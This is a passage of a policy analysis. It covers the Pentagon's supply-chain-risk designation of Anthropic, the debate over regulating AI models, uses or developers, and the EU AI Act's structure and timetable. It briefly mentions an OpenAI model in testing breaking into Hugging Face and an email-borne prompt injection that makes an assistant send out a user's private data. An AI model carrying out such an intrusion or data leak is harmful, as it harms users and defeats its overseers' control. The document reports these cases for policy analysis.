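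The majority's examples of past trouble are fairly weak. The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

In the other example, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

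The point about future versions is stronger, because a model might pass every test and still refuse an unusual order in combat. But this is true of any model trained to refuse some requests, including OpenAI's and Google's. The difference between Anthropic and these competitors was that Anthropic had rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Accepting it would not by itself have changed how Claude behaved, since the disputed limits were in the contract and not in the model.

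| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data and other manipulation |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
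| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The disagreement about why the government acted is harder to reconcile.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

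Her warning could apply to OpenAI. A supplier that runs its own safety systems in the cloud has more power to deny the military a function than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, so it seems to fit the majority's definition at least as well. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the decision leaves contractors in general less certain of their position.

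On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, although the law's legislative history points to different threats.

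On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until a court decides otherwise, the 2018 law allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

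### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can question the Secretary of War or cut the budget. Neither has comparable power over the chief executive of an AI company. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful military use because it disapproves, it has some control over national defence without having to answer for the results. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority took this view, writing that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

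A developer may also misjudge what soldiers need. Suppose a hundred drones are approaching a ship and the crew has seconds to respond. A rule that requires a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed, and it would not protect any civilians if the ship were far out at sea. Anthropic might agree to an exception for this case, but it cannot foresee every case that would need one. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it would mean that an operation could depend on getting approval by phone from someone in San Francisco.

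Reliability matters even if nobody invokes a restriction. Military software often combines products from several companies, and an officer may not know which model is inside. If each supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check every operation against every list and guess how each company would interpret words such as "mass" or "autonomous". Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

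These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's systems to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer said that the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

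The Pentagon can reply that cancelling its own contract would leave Claude inside its contractors' products. Katsas accepted this argument and saw no need for a slow inquiry into every contractor's use. The argument is a reasonable one for keeping Claude out of military systems, but it does not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude at all.

### The case for Anthropic

Companies turn down work and set conditions on what they sell, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions when it began using Claude. Anthropic also knows things about its product that a customer may not. Amodei told Michael in January that the company based the proposed limits on its understanding of its models' abilities and failures, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Similarly, an engine manufacturer can refuse to certify its engine for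 a certain altitude without trying to direct air force operations.

The term "all lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does, and the law sets few limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it is a directive that the Pentagon wrote itself and can change. Many surveillance rules date from a time when agencies could collect far more information than their staff could read. For example, an agency can buy location records from data brokers that it would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A capable model could combine millions of these records into an account of where each person goes and whom they meet, possibly without breaking any law.

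Anthropic argued this in the negotiations, saying that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In a brief supporting the company, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) also argue that existing law is inadequate. They warn that applying AI tools to the government's huge collections of personal data could invade privacy, discourage people from speaking freely, and make discriminatory profiling easier.

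Anthropic's critics are right that nobody elected the company to fill gaps in the law, and that it can rewrite its restrictions whenever it likes, as it did with its rules on political campaigning. Its refusal also does little to prevent either use if a competitor supplies a similar model. But the absence of a law is a poor reason to require a company to help. Congress could settle both questions by setting limits that bind every supplier and the Pentagon. Until it does, if Anthropic doesn't decide how its model may be used, the decision falls mostly to the officials who want to use it.

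### No threshold behind the contract

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no thresholds for operating autonomous weapons or for surveillance, so they would not replace a restriction on these uses that a developer gave up. Anthropic had restricted these uses for the Pentagon only in its contract.

The closest thresholds in Anthropic's framework would not fill the gap. The automated research threshold could at most cover inventing weapons, not firing them. The sabotage threshold addresses the danger that a model will act against the people in charge of it, so it would not apply to a model that tracks protesters for a ministry as instructed. A surveillance programme could also do lasting damage to a democracy without meeting the framework's definition of a catastrophe.

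The safeguards that thresholds trigger would not help much either. Most aim to keep dangerous abilities away from outsiders the developer does not trust, and a country's own defence ministry is usually among the first institutions to qualify for verified access. A developer could follow its framework fully and still supply the model for both uses that Anthropic refused.

### A limit that may expire

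Anthropic defended its two restrictions differently. Its main argument for the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Under a capability threshold, a developer usually adds restrictions as a model becomes more capable, but this restriction would become harder to defend as the model improved.

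For example, suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers.

- Launchers identified: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Other vehicles misidentified: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

If the system fired at everything it identified, about five in six strikes would hit the wrong vehicle, and no responsible army would use it. If a later model misidentified only 0.01 per cent of the other vehicles, it would hit about one wrong vehicle along with the 19 launchers, and human crews might do worse. A good test result would not prove the system reliable, because an enemy could still fool it by disguising the launchers, but Anthropic could no longer object simply that the technology made too many mistakes.

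The same improvement makes surveillance more dangerous. A model that searches a mass of private messages for a government's critics does more harm when it finds nearly all of them. Anthropic raised one concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and better models could resolve that. But its main objection was that AI makes possible a new kind of surveillance that the law does not yet adequately address, and this problem becomes more pressing as models improve.

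The argument about weapons concerns government abuse of power as well as mistakes. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on both autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with enough reliable autonomous weapons would not need their consent. Anyone who considers this a more serious danger than mistakes will want the restriction to remain after the technical problems are solved.

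Anthropic would therefore do well to separate the two reasons. For reliability, it could agree with the Pentagon on a test, such as a maximum rate of misidentified targets under realistic conditions, including attempts at deception. The military would then know what it had to show before the restriction ended, and Anthropic would find it harder to drop the restriction just to keep a contract. No such test could resolve the objection to mass surveillance, because a model that passed would be better at the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

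## The argument over regulating models, uses or developers

A law limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons would regulate uses of AI. Lawmakers can also regulate the company that develops a model, or the model itself, for example by requiring tests before release. The choice resembles the one developers make between use restrictions and capability thresholds. But a law can also bind people who never accepted a developer's terms and give rights to outsiders such as the rental applicants.

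| Approach | What brings the rule into force | Who must comply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A property of the model, such as its abilities or the computing used to train it | The developer | Test the model for help with weapons before release |
| Use-based | A particular application of AI | Mostly deployers and users | Assess the risks before ranking tenants with AI |
| Conduct-based | A harmful act, with or without AI | Whoever commits it | Do not refuse tenants because of their ethnicity |
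| Entity-based | The developer's size or spending | Large developers | Report regularly on dangerous abilities and security |

### The case for regulating use

Matt Perault (2025), head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should concentrate on enforcing laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade, which already apply to people who use AI. He compares this to the way the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not prescribe how to make hammers. He would have governments train prosecutors, for instance, and add new laws only where there is evidence of a risk.

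The firm has a financial interest in the outcome, though Perault's argument still deserves an answer on its merits. The firm invests in startups, which Perault expects to suffer most from rules on models. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey for a campaign group, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm also helped launch a $100 million political fund and has invested in AI companion apps and in a company that runs fake accounts to promote products. Strict new rules on use would hurt such businesses too, so the firm stands to gain most from relying mainly on existing law, as Perault recommends.

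The case for regulating uses starts from the idea that harm happens when someone uses a model. For example, when a landlord uses a model to rank applicants, they lose nothing until he acts on the ranking. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, adds that rules on high-risk applications make the people most responsible directly liable. But some harm occurs during development. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing and had no customers. Testing could be called a use, but a rule that covered it would regulate development.

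Perault's approach also requires the authorities to find out who used a model and for what. That is realistic for a bank, which keeps records, but less so for a landlord whose rejected applicants do not know he used AI. Developers disclose little that would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which they averaged 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world, their lowest score in any area. Developers may not know much about this themselves, as the hidden virology platform showed.

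The difficulty is greatest when an anonymous user causes a single catastrophe. Suppose an attacker with $50,000 in assets does $500 million of damage, and the police have a one-in-ten chance of identifying him.

- The most he can pay: $50,000, or 0.01 per cent of the damage
- The payment he can expect: 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000

The threat of prison deters many people, but not someone who expects to die in the attack, and even a guaranteed conviction would come after the deaths. To stop him, the law has to regulate the materials he needs, the model, or his access to it before he attacks.

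Existing law covers many harmful uses. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and so is fraud, whether a person or a model writes the emails. But a landlord who rejects someone because a model misread a payslip may have broken no law, and government agencies may be able to combine purchased location records legally. Comparing a model to a hammer also favours the case for regulating uses rather than models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws instead on the US agencies that regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, which require manufacturers or operators to get approval in advance. The aircraft comparison can fit a general-purpose model when it helps with virology, even if the same model is closer to a hammer when it ranks tenants.

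Perault's remaining objection is that rules on models burden developers, especially small ones. Willison (2024) quotes Howard making a similar point about liability, which Howard thought would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to build general-purpose tools. Speakers on an a16z podcast added that a law on development has to define the systems it covers, and that definitions of AI soon look out of date. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* supports the point about ageing. It cites a projection that over 200 notable models will exceed a common legal threshold for training compute by 2030, whereas no model on the market had reached it when the US government first adopted it in 2023. The burden on small developers depends on the law, however, because lawmakers can exempt those that spend less than a certain amount.

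The firm now accepts some scrutiny of models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it suggests that a federal office test models for help with weapons of mass destruction and for the ability to evade human control. It would also have developers of the more powerful base models disclose basic facts, such as intended uses. These proposals are much weaker than a capability threshold, because a developer would not have to act on a worrying test result.

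### The case for regulating models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They considered sector-specific rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could benefit if licensing kept out smaller rivals.

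One argument against regulating only uses was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Models tend to improve smoothly overall as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Fewer dispute that users find abilities the developer missed. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. An official who supervises only hospitals and power stations would not notice when a public chatbot became able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

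The same unpredictability makes pre-release tests less reliable. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions whether regulators could predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for driving and medicine, though drivers and doctors must also pass tests before they start. Anderljung and colleagues want both pre-release tests and evaluation in use, because a test can establish whether a model helps with a known danger but cannot reveal a skill that nobody thought to look for.

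They also argued that developers struggle to keep a released model from misuse. For example, a criminal can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out the user's private data when it reads the message. Developers have since built much stronger classifiers, though some attackers still get through. Unlike punishment, such safeguards can work without anyone knowing who sent the request, which helps against anonymous users but also means that they block the virologist. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that whether an answer is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during development, which is one of the best arguments for regulating use.

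Supporters of regulating models before release also worried that a model's abilities would spread beyond its developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A month later, a team at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. The team took its model offline, partly over safety concerns, but left the code available. Supporters argued that governments have to act before release because criminals and hostile governments will ignore any rules on using a dangerous model once they have it. But a national law cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing a similar model, so it may only delay the spread.

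These arguments are persuasive for a one-off catastrophe but do not help the rental applicants. In the United States, a law requiring approval before release might also face a free speech challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that, even if the First Amendment protects language models, approval procedures can include enough legal safeguards for developers.

### How many people a rule on use affects

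Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in 2024 that regulating use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more activity than regulating the technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further and predicted that officials would have to check everyone's use of everything and end up with "universal surveillance". The policy analyst Dean Ball quotes both in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*.

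*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. The bill defined decisions about such access so broadly that a company might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Texas legislators were still seriously considering the bill in March 2025.

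In a hypothetical case, if 100,000 businesses each spent 20 hours a year complying with a rule on use, and ten developers each spent 20,000 hours a year complying with a rule on models, the businesses would spend 2 million hours in total and the developers 200,000.

- Rule on use: 100,000 × 20 = 2,000,000 hours
- Rule on models: 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 hours

The rule on use takes ten times as much work in total, although each business does very little. It may still be worthwhile, because the two rules protect people from different things.

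The warning that regulating uses would require surveillance is less convincing. A housing authority can enforce a ban on discrimination by investigating complaints and inspecting records, without watching every landlord. Officials would need constant monitoring only if they had to catch each misuse before it did harm. Rules on models can also lead to surveillance, carried out by companies instead of officials. Mowshowitz thought that rules on the technology would leave users free because the developer could handle everything, but developers have handled it partly by scanning requests, retaining data and checking identity documents.

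### Use and conduct

Ball replied that Hammond and Mowshowitz had overlooked a third option, regulating conduct, which he preferred. Under this approach, the government prohibits theft or fraud by any means and updates the law if AI makes a new crime possible. Regulating use, by contrast, means writing rules for AI in classrooms, police departments, insurance companies and so on.

Ball took his example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when a researcher pointed his phone at his own face and asked the model to guess his mood. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball wondered whether ChatGPT had become illegal in European schools. Teachers may legally guess a pupil's mood from the pupil's expression, so he saw no obvious reason to forbid a model from doing the same.

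By this definition, Perault is mostly defending rules on conduct, since he wants to enforce laws that make no exception for AI. This avoids much of the paperwork that critics blame on rules on use. But treating people and machines alike can miss a change of scale. A teacher notices a few faces in a lesson, while software could record every pupil's expression every second and keep the results for years. If that is harmful, legislators have to address it in a new law, which will probably have to mention the technology.

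Hammond replied below the post that he also preferred conduct rules to the European approach, but that they had little to do with his case for using compute thresholds to choose which developers to oversee. A government can punish fraud and also ask a handful of companies what they are building. In the same exchange on Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that he was willing to leave developers to the market and existing law, with an informal way to alert the government if something went wrong in training, though a year later he was proposing something more formal.

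### Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million worth of computing to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, test for "critical harms" such as mass casualties or over $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

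Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

SB 1047 would have done nothing about the landlord's ranking, which involves a critical decision and sensitive data. But the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, and Newsom's criteria work badly for those. Someone at home who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus is not in a high-risk environment, is not making a decision about anyone, and does not have to provide sensitive data. A law that used only these criteria would miss the request that worried the bill's supporters most. The complaint about basic functions is also weak, because the duties fell mainly on the developer.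 A person using the model to summarise an email would have had nothing extra to do.

Newsom's other objection was better. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. That month OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at coding and was probably below the bill's threshold. His warning is a good reason to measure dangerous abilities more directly, but not to regulate use. It is also a reason to cover more models, while the complaint about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer activities. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto message faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

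In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi doubted that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were his real ones and pointed to heavy lobbying. Newsom still conceded that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress. It is hard to accept both points and rely only on rules that apply after someone has misused a model.

*The California Report*, by experts Newsom convened after the veto, offers a more useful principle, that a threshold should fit the purpose of the law. Lawmakers can base it on the number of employees if they want to spare small companies, on test results for dual-use abilities if they want to prevent misuse of those abilities, or on the number of users if they worry about society's dependence on a model. On this principle, California needed a better measure of danger for SB 1047 and a different law for landlords.

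### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies. Their example law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Some advocates of regulating developers compare them to banks. Regulators can approve medicines product by product because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With financial products, they also supervise the bank, because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank fails. An AI company can likewise create danger without releasing a model, for instance by letting a foreign government steal a powerful training method or by quietly abolishing its internal checks. The Hugging Face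 break-in fits this argument well.

The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report separately before a decision likely to increase them substantially. Because the law would apply to the company whatever its tests found, the company could not escape it by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities, as it could if the law took effect only after it discovered one.

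A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot. The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from smaller developers. The law would not apply to a company that spent $50 million adapting an open-weight model until it gave expert help with viruses. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such abilities spread widely. They fear that strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure.

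*The California Report* cautions against relying on generic facts about a company, such as its number of employees. Spending on AI research is a better guide to who might build a dangerous model, though still an indirect one. Even after choosing which companies to regulate, regulators would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires, so they might well end up writing capability thresholds into the rules for those companies.

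### Separate layers that refer to each other

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recommends separating two layers of law. Frontier laws would address exceptional dangers from the most capable models, such as mass casualties. Other laws would address discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data, which depend on how people use a system. Maldonado says the layers should refer to each other where appropriate, but lawmakers should not use the frontier category to address every concern about AI.

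Most participants in the debate could accept some combination of rules on models, uses and developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, describes frontier rules as complementing rules on use. Anderljung and colleagues called their proposed frontier rules one part of a broader set of policies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for some rules on use. Even a16z wants the government to test models for a few extreme dangers. Participants disagree more about which kind of rule should come first and how much each kind should require.

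Referring incidents from one layer of regulation to another could help in practice. Suppose a hospital finds that a model has started giving dangerous advice about drug doses. Under a reporting system like the one *The California Report* recommends, developers would have to report such incidents and users could do so voluntarily. The agency receiving the report could alert both the health regulator and the officials who oversee the developer. Regulators could then learn of harms they had not thought to list in advance, although *The California Report* warns that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it.

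Separating the layers works for the clearest cases, such as a new pathogen or a biased tenant ranking. It helps less with hacking, which causes ordinary harm every day and might one day cause a catastrophe, or with mass surveillance, which better models make cheaper. A single practice can also cause several kinds of harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) gives the example of companies using AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, which can harm customers' privacy and finances.

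The boundary also affects which government may act. In its roadmap, a16z proposes that Congress regulate model development while states regulate harmful uses. Suppose a state then required every chatbot to refuse to rank rental applicants unless the landlord confirmed that a person would review the result. The state would call this a housing rule, but the developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and would argue that the rule therefore regulates development, which only Congress could do.

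## How laws combine the two

The European Union has less trouble with the boundary between rules on models and rules on uses because its AI Act contains both. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a tenant-screening program. A provider, in the Act's terms, is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. In the United States, state legislatures have written the two kinds of rule into separate laws, and Congress has passed no general law of either kind.

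### Bans, high-risk uses and powerful models

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, including scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet to build a face recognition database, and using AI to exploit a person's age or disability in a way likely to cause serious harm. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

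The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks a ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and the provider has no adequate safeguards, such as refusal training, classifiers or usage restrictions. A deployer breaks a ban only by using a system for that purpose. The provision therefore combines a use restriction on deployers with a test for providers that depends partly on what their systems can do.

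Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Anthropic's usage policy covers many of the same uses, but the Act places more of the burden on whoever builds the system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. Separate rules cover AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

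The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including with adversarial prompts), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than this suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

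The Commission can also adjust both parts of the law without a new statute. It may change the compute threshold and the list in Annex III, which it must review every year (European Commission, 2025).

### Where the two parts meet

A company that builds tenant-screening software on someone else's model needs to know what the model can do and what its developer allows. The AI Act requires the developer to provide documentation covering both. *Annex XII* of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the acceptable use policies that apply to the model. Under *Article 53*, the documentation must also give the software company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act does not prescribe what the use policy should contain, so a developer with hardly any restrictions can comply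 by documenting the few it has.

The wording of a use policy may soon matter much more. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. For a general-purpose system, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider's terms, usage policy and advertising present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes the banned use.

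According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding human review does not change a system's intended purpose, so review alone cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category. This could be awkward for Anthropic, which allows Claude to rank rental applicants if a qualified person reviews the result. A developer that permits a sensitive use under careful conditions might take on the full duties of a high-risk provider, which it might have avoided by banning the use everywhere. Some developers may decide that a ban is cheaper. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

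Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Under the amended article, the original provider must normally help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving the new provider access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

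That exception is fair to a developer that never wanted its system used that way, but it gives developers another reason to ban a use instead of setting conditions. A company that ignores the ban then has to assess a system it did not build, even though it has the least information about how the system fails. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises companies to work out in advance which changes would trigger new obligations, since systems change often and people keep finding new uses for them.

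### The virologist and the landlord in Europe

A virologist in Lyon who asks a chatbot why her virus will not grow is not doing anything that the AI Act bans in Article 5 or lists as high-risk in Annex III. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, but a general chatbot does not qualify. The duties fall on the developer, which must assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and must reduce that risk, which it can do by blocking her question. The Act gives her no right to an answer, and the developer faces less legal risk from blocking too much virology than from blocking too little.

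The landlord's request is harder to classify because Annex III does not mention private renting. It covers public assistance, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that ranks applicants for social housing. A private landlord's request is more likely to fall under the entry on creditworthiness. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, creditworthiness is a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, and a credit score can be a ranking. A system meant to produce such scores for decisions about access to housing is high-risk.

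The landlord asked for a ranking from most to least reliable. His request seems to fit the draft definition if he means tenants who will pay the rent, but probably not if he means tenants who will look after the garden, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. A model that reads payslips and references will tend to mix the two meanings. If he also gives it the applicants' social media posts, he might come close to breaching Article 5's ban on social scoring, which covers treating people badly because of their behaviour in an unrelated setting.

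Suppose a landlord's request that a chatbot rank thirty applicants is high-risk. If the chatbot's provider intended it for such uses, the landlord is a deployer and has to oversee the ranking and tell the applicants about it. If the provider ruled out such uses, the landlord might become the provider under Article 25 and need technical documentation and a formal assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether typing a request into a chatbot changes its purpose under that article. A landlord renting out a late parent's house may avoid all these duties, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer.

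Unlike Anthropic's policy, the Act lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main reasons for that decision. Until this right applies, applicants can rely on the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

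### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk but gives little detail on how to do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

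The safety chapter makes the companies' own frameworks part of European regulation. Each signatory must write and follow a Safety and Security Framework, and must give access to it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can already do, which gives the company a capability threshold to watch for.

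Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, even if their voluntary policies omit them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This fills some gaps in those policies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 but, as a signatory, has to consider manipulation for Europe. Anthropic has to consider cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

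The framework must also identify who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people assigned them must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. This could make it harder for executives to overrule an underfunded safety team, though the Code still leaves release decisions to the company.

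### A timetable that favours one kind of rule

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
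| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

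The AI Office can therefore already penalise a developer that neglects biological risks, but no high-risk duties will apply to the landlord for another year. The EU designed the law in the opposite order. Its original 2021 proposal dealt with uses, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later.

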